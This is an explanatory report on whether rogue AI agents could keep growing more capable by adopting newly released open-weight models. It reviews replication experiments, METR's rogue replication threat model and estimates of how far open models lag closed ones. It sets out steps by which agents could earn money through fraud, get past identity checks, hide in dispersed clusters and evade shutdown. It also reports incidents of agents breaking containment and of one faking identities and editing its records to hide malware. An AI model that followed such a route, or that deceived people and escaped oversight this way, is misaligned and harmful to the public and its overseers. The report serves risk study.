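# Could rogue AI agents upgrade themselves by adopting each new open-weight model?

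## Rogue AI agents and open-weight models

A rogue AI agent is an AI agent that acts outside the control of any person or organisation. Since 2023, researchers have studied whether such an agent could copy itself, get hold of computers and avoid shutdown. A related question is how it might become more capable over time. Training a new model is expensive, and developers guard their best ones. But several companies publish models that anyone can download, and they release better ones every few months. An agent that switched to each better release would become more capable purely through other people's work. This report calls this passive upgrading.

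### Models, harnesses and agents

A language model takes in text and produces text, and nearly all of its abilities are stored in its weights. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes these as the billions of numerical parameters that training adjusts and that represent the model's knowledge. The weights are stored as files, so anyone who has the files and a machine with enough memory can run the model, and a copy works as well as the original.

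A model by itself only produces text. To turn it into an agent, someone adds a harness, software that gives the model tools, a memory and a loop in which to act. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) describe this loop in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, where they call the harness "scaffolding". The harness sends the model a prompt that states a goal and lists the available actions. The model writes out its reasoning and then its next action, such as a command to run or a web page to open. The harness carries out the action, adds the result to the prompt and sends it back to the model, repeating this until the task ends.

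An agent's memory is therefore mostly outside the weights, in the prompt and in files that the harness keeps. The model can also be replaced. Kinniment and colleagues built four agents from three models and three harnesses. They used one harness with both the public version of OpenAI's GPT-4 and a pre-release version. They gave Claude-v1.3, made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic, a harness with the same features but a differently formatted prompt.

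### Why nobody can take published weights back

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* defines closed-weight models as those whose parameters are private, so users can reach them only through interfaces the developer controls. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model's parameters. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that a model is like a helper, and that some companies control your dealings with the helper while others let you take it home.

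People often call open-weight models "open source", usually wrongly. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of these releases leave out the training data and training pipeline. A rogue agent would not need either to run the model.

A developer can publish a closed model's weights later, but cannot take them back once people have downloaded them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI was able to restore the previous version for everyone because all users reached the model through its servers. OpenAI also published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people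 were downloading more than three million times a month when the paper was written. If that model had shown a similar fault, OpenAI could have made it harder to find by no longer offering it, but would have had no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they already had.

The developer of a closed model can also check who its customers are, watch for misuse and ban accounts. When someone runs downloaded weights on a private machine, no requests pass through the developer's servers, so the developer can't monitor that use or cut it off. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) identifies the public release of weights as the critical point, because others can then copy, modify, host and redistribute the model beyond the developer's sight or influence.

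Fixes to open models are also voluntary. Tse and colleagues note that the host of a closed model can roll out a correction to all users at once, while a correction to an open model reaches only those who choose to install it. A rogue agent could adopt the releases that make it more capable and ignore the ones that make it safer. The safety training already in the weights might not hold either. AISI says that refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, is often easy to reverse for anyone who has the weights. Hugging Face, which runs the best-known public hub for models, lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", according to CBS News. The term refers to models from which someone has removed the tendency to refuse.

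### From autonomous replication to rogue populations

Researchers began measuring whether AI agents can keep themselves going fairly recently. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) trace the idea to July 2023, when METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and was then called ARC Evals, proposed the threat model of "autonomous replication and adaptation", or ARA. Kinniment and colleagues at METR gave it a four-part definition, under which a system is capable of ARA to the extent that it can make money, turn money or other resources into more computing power, install its own weights and harness on new machines and improve itself, and notice when a strategy is failing and try another.

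The researchers then gave their four agents twelve tasks they considered easier than ARA. One task was to set up GPT-J, an openly published model, on a rented server. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, and the researchers judged them far from capable of ARA.

Kinniment and colleagues deliberately did not require an agent to escape from its developer to meet their definition, because its weights might instead be leaked or stolen. The same reasoning covers weights that a developer publishes on purpose. They also listed ways a large number of copies might improve: paying for more or faster computation, fine-tuning themselves, writing better harnesses and possibly training more advanced successors. The list does not include adopting a better model released by someone else.

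AI companies soon adopted the idea but have since partly dropped it. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) recount that METR set out a "rogue replication" threat model in 2024, in which agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. They also write that Anthropic's safety policy first treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards, but that Anthropic reduced it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from the relevant thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer holds up releases.

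Self-replication means that an agent sets up a working copy of itself on another machine. The copy needs the weights, the harness and the instructions to carry on. In 2025, Pan and colleagues had an open-weight model do this on a machine the agent could already access. Air and colleagues, at Palisade Research, had agents hack a deliberately vulnerable server and then copy themselves onto it. In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman reported experiments at Anthropic in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* and concluded that small models may be months away from replicating across cheap household devices. There would be no central point at which to shut off such a population.

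The word "rogue" has come to cover quite different events. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) uses it for AI that has escaped human control and pursues its own goals. Only the lack of control matters for passive upgrading, so an agent still following the last instruction of an owner who has lost track of it is as rogue as one with its own plans. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, October 2026) distinguishes breaking into other people's systems and breaking out of containment from full escape. AI agents have already done the first two, but Sourbut still considered full escape hypothetical.

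The best-known recent case shows why the distinction is needed. In July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work in isolation found a shared channel during an evaluation, and some 700 of them attacked Hugging Face. ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* notes that they earned nothing, held no money and bought no computing power. They did run code on machines they had no right to use, but someone else was paying for all of them, and OpenAI began shutting the runs down once its monitoring flagged them on 19 July. The agents were out of bounds for days, but they could not have kept running after OpenAI decided to stop them.

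A rogue population consists of many rogue agents that copy themselves and buy or steal their own computing power. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a very similar self-sustaining population that outlives its original task and keeps running without authorisation. Researchers have not settled whether open-weight models make this more likely. Tse and colleagues left loss of control out of their framework because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does, and they promise to add it if such evidence appears.

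### One passive upgrade, step by step

Suppose a rogue agent runs an open-weight model on a machine it has rented or hijacked, and a developer publishes a better model. The agent has to learn of the release, which should be easy because developers announce new models publicly and a harness can check a model hub every day. The agent can then use the developer's own test scores to make a first guess at whether the new model is worth switching to.

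The agent then needs to get the weights. Air and colleagues saw agents do something close to this without prompting. In most successful runs, the agent copied the weights from the machine it was already using. In a smaller share, it worked out that the same weights were on Hugging Face and downloaded them. But the researchers had already picked the model, so these runs are evidence that agents can download weights and offer little evidence about whether they would decide to upgrade.

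An agent also needs graphics processors (GPUs) with enough memory to hold the new model's weights. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, takes up about 119 gigabytes, and Air and colleagues ran it on two of Nvidia's H100 processors. The smaller Qwen3.6-27B ran on a single A100, an older chip. The largest open models need considerably more memory. If a new model is too big for the agent's machine, the agent must get a bigger machine or wait for a smaller model.

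Once the new model is running, the agent connects its harness to it. This can require only a new address and model name, but different models need tools and instructions formatted differently, so a careless swap may work badly. Notes, task lists and passwords carry over because they are text in files, but anything the old model learned in training does not, because it is stored in that model's weights.

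A sensible agent would then compare the new model with the old one on tasks with known answers. If the new model does worse, the agent deletes it and has lost some time. If it does better, the agent gradually moves its work to the new model, starting with a few tasks, and passes the weights to other members of the population whose machines can hold them. The agent can keep the old weights on disk as a fallback.

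In none of the experiments covered in this report does an agent go through the whole upgrade sequence on its own initiative, but some of the steps have been demonstrated. Because closed models cannot copy their own weights, Air and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 try to install Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on the hacked machine. They succeeded in 81% and 33%, respectively, of the runs in which they did not refuse. An agent can evidently set up a model other than the one it runs on, although the model installed here did worse on the same test.

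The same experiments suggest what an agent could gain by switching to a newer model. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and its successor Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have the same number of parameters, and both ran on one A100 with the same harness. The older model took full control of the target in 36% of runs and never produced a working copy in 25 attempts. The newer one took full control in 81% of runs and produced a working copy in 4 of 31 attempts, or 13%. If the two models were equally good at copying, all four successes would still fall to the newer one about one time in twelve, so that difference could be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the increase in takeovers.

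A passive upgrade, in which an agent adopts a newly released open-weight model, requires only a download and a machine that can run the model. To train its own model, an agent would need the computing power and expertise of an AI company, and to steal a closed model, it would have to get past such a company's security.

### The level a population can reach

A simple formula captures how far this process can carry a rogue population. Let C(m) be the capability of an open-weight model m, p(m) the date of its publication and h(m) the hardware it needs. Let H be the hardware the population has, and d its adoption delay, the time between a model's publication and the population's use of it. The population's level at time t is then

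L(t) = max { C(m) : p(m) ≤ t − d and h(m) ≤ H }

The population's capability at time t is that of the best model that fits on its machines and was released by t minus the adoption delay.

While H and d stay the same, L cannot fall, because it is the maximum over a set of models that only grows. More models meet the date condition as time passes, and none drops out, since nobody can recall published weights. If a new release is no better, the population keeps the model it already has. This assumes that the agents test a model before switching to it; a population that trusted a misleading score could move to a worse model and stay there until it noticed.

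Losing hardware, by contrast, can make a population of rogue agents less capable. Take the rates of successful copying that Air and colleagues measured as a rough stand-in for capability, and suppose that the four Qwen models in their tests were the only ones in the world. Before the 3.6 series came out, a population with single A100s would have had a rate of 0%, and one with pairs of H100s a rate of 19%. Once Qwen3.6-27B had come out and the adoption delay had passed, both would have had a rate of 33%, because the newer, smaller model fits on either machine. But if the second population had lost its H100s before then and had only A100s left, its rate would have dropped to 0%.

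The formula also shows how far a rogue population would trail the frontier, the highest capability that any released model has reached. If open models match closed ones after g months, a population with ample hardware trails the frontier by g + d months, and one with little hardware trails by more. AISI estimated that open models lag by 4 to 7 months in hacking skills, so with an adoption delay (d) of one month, a population with ample hardware would trail by 5 to 8 months. If developers stopped releasing open models, the population's capability could keep rising for d months as it adopted the last releases, and would then stay constant until its hardware changed.

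The level therefore depends on how good the published models are, when they appear, how quickly the agents adopt them, how much hardware the agents hold, and how much hardware a given capability requires. That last requirement falls as small models improve. Using a single number for capability is a simplification, since AISI found that the open model GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on long ones. The formula also leaves out improvements the agents make themselves, such as fine-tuning a model or writing a better harness, so a population that did either well could exceed L(t).

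## Two views of where new releases would take rogue agents

Each better open-weight model lets rogue agents become more capable, provided they have machines that can run it. But everyone else gets better models too, including the people trying to shut the agents down. Researchers who worry most about rogue agents think harm depends on absolute capability, meaning what an agent can do regardless of what anyone else can do. Those who worry less think it depends on relative capability, meaning how capable the agent is compared with the defenders, companies and governments it encounters.

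### The argument from absolute capability

Suppose an agent at capability level D can do serious damage, for example by guiding someone through the production of a pathogen. A closed model reaches D first. A rogue population with ample hardware reaches it after open models catch up and the population adopts them, perhaps 5 to 8 months later going by AISI's estimate for hacking skills. The frontier would have moved on by then, but a better model would not make the pathogen less infectious. Unless people use the extra months to build protection that works against an attacker at level D, the delay only postpones the harm.

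Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2024 that the damage would also be permanent. In *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, he called open release a severe threat and wrote that the world was approaching a point of no return. He expects AI development to do mostly good and be difficult to stop until powerful AI systems can replicate and adapt, at which point he thinks it will be too late to stop. He wanted AI safety researchers to make a non-proliferation treaty their first priority.

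Passive upgrading makes this worry more pressing, because an agent may need less capability to survive (level S) than to do serious damage (level D). If S is well below D, the first rogue populations would seem fairly harmless, and the authorities would have little reason to spend much on finding them. The agents would then only have to keep running until a developer released an open-weight model at level D. Anyone who judged the danger by the agents' initial capabilities would underestimate it.

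A commenter on Ségerie's post pointed out that replication with human help will become feasible before fully autonomous replication does. A person can open the accounts, pay the first bills and pass the identity checks, then lose track of the agent or stop caring what it does.

A surviving population of rogue agents could also make it harder to slow AI development. A government can find the employees of other AI projects and order them to stop, but rogue agents doing their own AI research would have no human employees and perhaps no building to search. Agents that relied entirely on passive upgrading would be less of an obstacle, because they would stop improving when other people stopped releasing models.

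Some of the most worried people now work at AI companies. According to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September 2026 that within a year AI could take over "the entire internet" with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked machines. Zhou and Freeman at Anthropic made a more cautious forecast in October, that self-replicating agents might spread slowly. They still advised people to harden their systems and prepare for a world in which such agents are here to stay, according to Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*.

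### METR's threat model, step by step

In AXRP's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), METR's founder, Beth Barnes, explained how her organisation builds a threat model. The evaluators start with a story of how something very bad might happen, work out what a model would have to do in it, and then look for experiments they can run. In November 2024 METR published such a story in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, which examines whether anything would prevent rogue agents from building a large population that can resist shutdown.

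The scenario starts with agents escaping human control. This may happen because a developer publishes a capable model, a thief steals one, or an agent copies its own weights out of the company that developed it. People may also set agents free deliberately.

The agents then need money. METR considered business email compromise, a fraud in which a criminal poses as a manager or supplier and persuades an employee to send a payment to the wrong account. It calculated that agents with 5% of this market would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. If an H100 processor rents for two dollars an hour, $100 million pays for about 5,700 of them for a year. That would be enough to run about 2,850 copies of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which Air and colleagues ran on two H100s, and each copy could serve several agents at once.

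Next, the agents have to turn the money into computing power. A rogue agent is not a legal person, so it may have trouble buying or renting processors from sellers that check their customers' identities. METR thought agents could probably get past basic checks with shell companies. They could also buy gaming GPUs in ordinary shops, and METR estimated that these made up about 10% of the computing power then available for running models.

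Finally, the agents have to avoid being shut down. METR proposed that they could spread themselves over many small, hidden clusters of machines, so the authorities could not stop the whole population by finding one. After talking to specialists, it concluded that agents could probably hide most of their clusters if they used known anonymity methods competently.

METR found no decisive barrier at any of these steps, but the outcome could still be unlikely. The 5% share is an assumption, and the agents would have to win it from human fraudsters who can use the same open models. The plan could also fail at any step. If an agent had an even chance of completing each of the four steps, only one attempt in sixteen would succeed. However, fifty independent attempts would have a 96% chance of producing at least one success, and a successful agent could copy itself. Real attempts would not be independent,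 because a defence that stops one agent will often stop others built on the same model.

Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at AISI divided the problem differently. They built RepliBench, a set of 86 test tasks, around four abilities: obtaining resources, getting model weights out of a developer's systems, replicating onto other computers, and persisting there for long periods. Open release removes most of the difficulty of getting the weights out, but an agent running an open model still needs the other three abilities.

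### A forecast for 2026

*AI 2027* is a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which a fictional company called OpenBrain builds a series of increasingly powerful models named Agent-1 to Agent-5. *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, 2025) is an alternative version in which rogue agents spread. In early 2026, a developer in this version builds the first model that can sustain itself. The first wave of rogue agents follows about six months later, when someone publishes a sufficiently capable model. Some people deploy it carelessly, while others deliberately release agents with instructions to replicate and some cryptocurrency to get started.

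In Ånestrand's scenario, the population of rogue agents grows exponentially to about 100,000 running copies by November 2026. About 70% of them work to earn money, often for whoever launched them, and another 20% carry out cyberwarfare with state backing. A further 7% pursue miscellaneous goals, and 3%, or about 3,000 agents, aim to cause destruction. He counts agents as rogue once nobody can control them, even if they still follow their owners' instructions. The destructive share is small partly because governments hunt those agents first. Governments can't remove the whole population without closing most data centres, which would cost too much, so they start monitoring computing power instead.

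Rogue agents in Ånestrand's scenario gain the most from passive upgrading, although he doesn't present it that way. He writes that in 2026 they can improve themselves only by fine-tuning or by writing better harnesses. Their biggest gain comes in early 2027. After China steals Agent-2, both the United States and China send out copies of it to wage cyberwarfare autonomously, and some copies rent servers from cloud companies. Someone at a cloud company extracts the weights and sells access on the dark web, while other people trick a few copies into handing over their weights. Within a month, anyone with enough computing power can run the model. Agent-2 soon replaces most of the models that rogue agents had been running, and their population grows to about a million copies. The agents do none of the research behind this improvement. In a reply beneath the scenario, a commenter who is apparently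 Ånestrand puts the limit at a few million copies because Agent-2 is so large.

By mid-October 2026, no population like this had come to light. On 9 October, Sourbut still described full escape as hypothetical. Exponential growth should have been visible well before November. If people had launched 1,000 agents by 1 July, the population would have had to double about every 18 days to reach 100,000 by 1 November, and would have stood at around 50,000 in mid-October. Ånestrand also expected the public to know about the agents, with news coverage and government teams working to track them down.

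Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* noted in August that every rogue AI incident reported by then had arisen while someone was testing models' hacking skills. Only the agents that attacked Hugging Face had broken out of containment. In other cases, an outside evaluator had given OpenAI's and Anthropic's models internet access by mistake, and AISI had given models access on purpose. The models involved were closed and ran on computers that their developers or testers controlled.

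Some of the behaviour was still close to what Ånestrand described. In AISI's tests, an agent invented several people and used them to try to persuade a maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. When someone noticed the malware, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. A rogue agent trying to avoid shutdown would need the same skills. In each incident Transformer covered, people took at least several days to detect the behaviour, and sometimes weeks or months. A few small rogue populations could therefore exist without anyone knowing, but tens of thousands of agents earning money and attacking infrastructure would be much harder to miss.

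It isn't clear why the forecast has failed so far. The published models may not be good enough yet, in which case the forecast may just be early. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 completed Anthropic's replication test from start to finish, but only in a simplified version without some of the security steps. It's also possible that few people have tried to launch such agents, or that existing defences have stopped the ones they launched. If ordinary defences are already enough, that supports the view that rogue agents will remain a nuisance.

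### The argument from relative capability

A rogue agent must get nearly everything it needs from people who would rather not provide it or who could deal with a competitor instead. A fraudulent email has to get past a company's filters and its accounts department. An agent selling honest work has to compete with closed models that do the job better. To take over a server, it has to find a weakness that the owner's tools have missed, and to stay hidden, it has to outwit investigators. Each step in METR's story is a contest, so if both sides get better models, the agent may be no more likely to win than before.

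The formula for a population's level shows how this could continue indefinitely. Let F(t) be the capability of the frontier at time t. A population with ample hardware trails it by g + d months, the lag of open models plus the adoption delay, so its shortfall in capability is

F(t) − F(t − g − d)

If the frontier rises by r points a month, the shortfall is r(g + d) points. At one point a month and a total delay of six months, the population stays six points behind, however many times it upgrades. If progress speeds up to two points a month with the same delay, the shortfall grows to twelve points. On this view, an agent could become far more capable than any 2026 model and still lose most of its contests.

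The shortfall only describes the quality of the models. Companies and states also have far more computing power, so they can run more copies and let each work on a problem for longer. In Ånestrand's scenario, leading AI companies help governments suppress the rogue agents, starting with those doing the most damage. In a companion post, *What if Agent-4 breaks out*, he calls the rogue agents of mid-2026 "too dumb to be a major concern". He departs from the main events of *AI 2027* only when Agent-4 escapes in October 2027, and Agent-4 is a frontier model, not a published one that trails the frontier.

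An older version of this argument held that rogue agents would have to improve themselves as fast as the leading companies improve their models, with only a fraction of the computing power. Passive upgrading largely answers that objection, because the agents would only need to wait for each new model to become available and have the hardware to run it.

Outside experts raised the hardware problem after Air and colleagues published their experiments. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* (2026), Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, said that copying a language model is nothing like copying a small computer worm. He thought a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not feasibly replicate itself because it needs too many resources. Security specialists also told Live Science that moving hundreds of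 gigabytes through a monitored company network would create a lot of suspicious traffic.

These objections apply most to agents that spread by breaking into company networks. On a rented server, downloading 119 gigabytes from a public model hub would look much like what other customers do. Mythos is also a closed model, so its size is weak evidence of whether a rogue agent could run the open models it can obtain. Watkins called the research a warning about where such threats are heading, but considered ransomware, stolen passwords and attacks on software suppliers more urgent. He saw the realistic near-term danger as criminals using AI agents to speed up familiar attacks.

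Anthropic's October post drew similar doubts. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Geo News that running a small model on cheap televisions was not a security crisis, and he saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Centre for Security and Emerging Technology said that autonomous spread is neither impossible nor certain, and that nobody yet knows how likely it is. Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, was more worried. He thought a worm might be hard to contain if it can improvise new ways into devices and doesn't depend on a central service.

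Cybernews reported in 2025 on Kimwolf, a botnet of more than 1.8 million Android devices, which shows that an attacker can hold a very large number of insecure machines at once. Ånestrand's rogue population reaches a similar size, 1.7 million copies, in mid-2027, but each copy needs far more computing power than one television box can supply. The internet kept working while Kimwolf was active, which is roughly what people mean when they predict that rogue agents will be a nuisance.

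When METR published its threat model in 2024, it said it was not prioritising rogue replication as a specific risk, but it considered some of the abilities involved, such as adaptation, important to many other risks. A commenter replying to Ségerie's post earlier that year gave a plausible reason for this approach, saying that researchers introduced autonomous replication mainly as a benchmark, because it roughly tracks other dangers and is easier to measure. The commenter added that Paul Christiano, who founded the organisation METR grew out of, regretted how far people had come to treat replication as a threat in its own right.

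According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), between September and November 2025 METR was instead working on assessing loss-of-control risk across the industry, measuring autonomous capabilities and the automation of AI research, and testing how well automated monitors watch AI systems. This doesn't imply that METR considers rogue agents harmless, since it could have moved staff to a more urgent problem without changing its mind about this one.

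The relative argument is convincing for fraud, competition for paid work and attacks on well-defended companies, where the agent has to beat someone. It's weaker where nobody is defending, or where the defender could use a better model but doesn't. In Ånestrand's scenario, destructive agents attack targets that human criminals usually ignore, such as disaster relief operations, and he expects poorer countries to suffer most. For a pathogen, absolute capability matters more, because a better model can't protect anyone until people have turned its advice into vaccines, filters or quarantines.

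### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement is about facts that researchers can measure: how many months open models trail closed ones, and whether that delay is growing or shrinking. A short delay would leave defenders little time and only a small advantage, while a long one would keep rogue agents much less capable than the companies and states that oppose them. The delay may also differ between hacking, biology and the long, unsupervised work an agent needs to do to support itself.

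A rogue agent might not switch to a better model. It would have to notice the release and judge the new model worth adopting. If it had goals of its own, it might also hesitate to hand its work to a model that doesn't share them. Even an agent that wanted to switch would need machines that can run the new model. If the best open models run only on expensive servers, agents running on hijacked household devices would gain little from them, unless small models improve quickly enough to make up for it.

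How much new releases matter depends on whether the models developers have already published are good enough for an agent to survive on its own. If they are, stopping new releases could limit how capable a rogue population becomes but could not prevent one from forming. If they aren't, a future release might make survival possible, and the decision to publish it would matter much more.

One open question is how long criminals take to adopt a new open model. Their record is the nearest available guide to how long rogue agents would take, since criminals also choose their own tools and ignore the developer's wishes. Another is whether defenders do anything useful in the months before an open model catches up. They may have access to a better model throughout that time and still leave their systems unpatched.

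## How far open models trail closed ones

AISI's estimate that open models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months covers only hacking skills. Estimates for other skills, or by other methods, range from about 2 to 10 months. Much of that spread comes from differences in how people measure the lag.

### Lag and gap

Researchers describe how far open-weight models trail closed ones in two ways. The gap is the difference in score between the best closed model and the best open-weight model on the same date. The lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. On a chart of the best closed and open-weight scores over time, the gap is the vertical distance between the two lines and the lag is the horizontal distance.

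Both measures need a score for each model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives each AI model a single score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It calculates the scores by fitting a statistical model to results from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. In Epoch's table from May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 scores 150.00 and GPT-5.5 Pro of April 2026 scores 159.35.

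The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2.6, which scores 151.60, on 20 April 2026. The first closed model in the table to score at least as much was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 153.45 and came out on 18 November 2025. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 both score lower than K2.6, with GPT-5.1 at 149.71. K2.6 therefore lagged closed models by 153 days, or about five months. The best closed model on 20 April was GPT-5.4 Pro with 157.73, which made the gap 6.1 points.

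Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro. The gap jumped to 7.8 points, but the lag only went from 153 days to 156, because it is counted from 18 November, when closed models passed K2.6's level. A better closed model widens the gap at once but doesn't affect the lag, which grows by one day each day until a better open model comes out.

Epoch estimates that from 1 January to 28 May 2026, open models trailed closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11 points. The lag differs from the five months in the example for two reasons. Epoch averages over every day in the period, including the weeks when the best open model was getting old, which makes the lag longer than on a release day. But Epoch also uses a lenient test for catching up, which makes the lag shorter. It randomly resamples its benchmark results many times, recalculates the scores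 each time, and treats an open model as level with a closed one if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples. An open model that is probably somewhat worse can therefore count as equal. When Epoch requires the open model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag rises to six months.

The 8-point gap offers a rough check on which of these estimates is closer. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, closed models take just under seven months to gain 8 points. Six months is therefore a better guide than four to when a rogue population could do what a closed model does today. The four-month figure measures how recent a closed model has to be before it is clearly better than the best open one.

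### Is the lag shrinking?

Epoch AI's estimates seem to show that open models' lag behind closed ones shrank sharply and then grew slightly. Epoch put the lag at about a year in 2024. In October 2025 it reported an average lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points, and by May 2026 the lag was four months.

These figures don't form a consistent series. The October 2025 average, a three-month lag, covers January 2023 to October 2025, which includes most of the period for which Epoch had earlier found a lag of about a year. Because the two estimates overlap so much, much of the fall must come from the change of method. The May 2026 average covers only five months, so a single strong release can move it a lot.

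Epoch also recalculates old scores as new test results come in. The July 2025 version of Kimi K2 scored 134.84 in the October table and 140.60 in the May one, while GPT-5 scored 150 in both. The gap shrank from 15 points to 9, though neither model had changed. A trend is therefore meaningful only if all its scores come from the same edition of the index.

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, did apply one edition throughout, using the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Of 324 open models, 23 beat every open model before them. For each of these record-setters, yaroslavvb counted back to the first closed model with the same score. The lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and reached its lowest point, 2.2 months, with DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It was 3.4 months for GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai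 released in June. All of these are release-day lags, so they show open models at their best moments.

Jamie Dborin, a founder of the company Doubleword, fitted a straight line to the same index and found that the lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026, but he didn't believe the projection. When he repeated the analysis on 18 individual benchmarks run by Artificial Analysis, the average lag stayed just under five months throughout (Dborin 2026, *Prediction*). He noted that a large share of the models' overall improvement had come in coding. Open models may have caught up mainly on the skills that carry the most weight in the headline index.

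Writing for SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) make a more careful case in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the lag is shrinking. They object to measuring it with any single long series, because a benchmark can't be used to distinguish models once most of them score near the top. They instead use separate benchmarks for three eras, and measure how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each. OpenAI's o1-preview opened the reasoning era in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1-0528 matched it 8.5 months later. Claude Opus 4.5 opened the agentic era in November 2025, and Kimi K2.6 passed it after 4.8 months. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era.

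Three eras are few data points, and the result for the last one depends on the choice of starting model. Cloutier and colleagues chose Opus 4.5 because most experts date the agentic era from it, but they acknowledge that GPT-5.2 did better on their own benchmarks. Open models took six months to pass GPT-5.2, so by that measure catch-up time fell from 8.5 months by less than half. OpenAI and Anthropic together also released a model every 51 days on average in this era, so about three newer models had come out by the time K2.6 passed Opus 4.5. Catch-up time to a fixed model therefore matters more for the argument from absolute capability than for the one from relative capability.

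Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open source software, took another approach in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). It used METR's measurements of the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. On that measure, open models lag by about 4.4 months, and at any moment the best closed models handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open ones. Mozilla also finds that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But Mozilla describes a gap that "resets every release cycle", which suggests that the rates won't hold for that long.

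Hugging Face's report for autumn 2026 gives one of the shortest estimates, with open models trailing closed ones by 2 to 5 months, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source*. Hugging Face's business depends on people using open models. Mozilla also favours open models, but its estimate of 4.4 months is close to Epoch's.

Together, these results support a shorter lag in 2026 than in late 2024. The evidence that the lag was still shrinking during 2026 is weak, because the average across 18 benchmarks is flat and the steepest trends come from release-day figures on coding-heavy tests.

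### Hacking skills

A rogue agent has more use for some skills than others, and government testers have looked most closely at hacking. The first of AISI's two kinds of test was a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a web application or working out what a piece of compiled software does. Eighteen need only a general technical background, 25 suit someone with one to three years in cybersecurity, 19 suit someone with up to ten years, and 8 require an expert. Each model had five attempts at each task. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

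In the second kind of test, the model had to break into and cross a simulated network by itself. AISI describes one of these networks in detail, "The Last Ones", which imitates a company with about 20 machines. A full attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, ending about as far along as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking.

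AISI treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has far fewer of them than narrow tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. A rogue agent would need both abilities, so the distinction hardly matters here. The networks had no defenders, which makes them easier to attack than a well-run company's systems. AISI's setup may also slightly understate the open models' abilities, since it did no special tuning to get the best out of them.

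AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so by its count the lag had shortened by mid-2026. It warns against assuming that trend will continue. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking skill that AISI has seen, and GLM-5.2 matched only models from before those jumps.

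The US counterpart to AISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the government's standards institute. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI agrees with AISI on hacking, placing GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6, a lag of about four months. It places GLM-5.2's overall capability level with that of GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of about six months.

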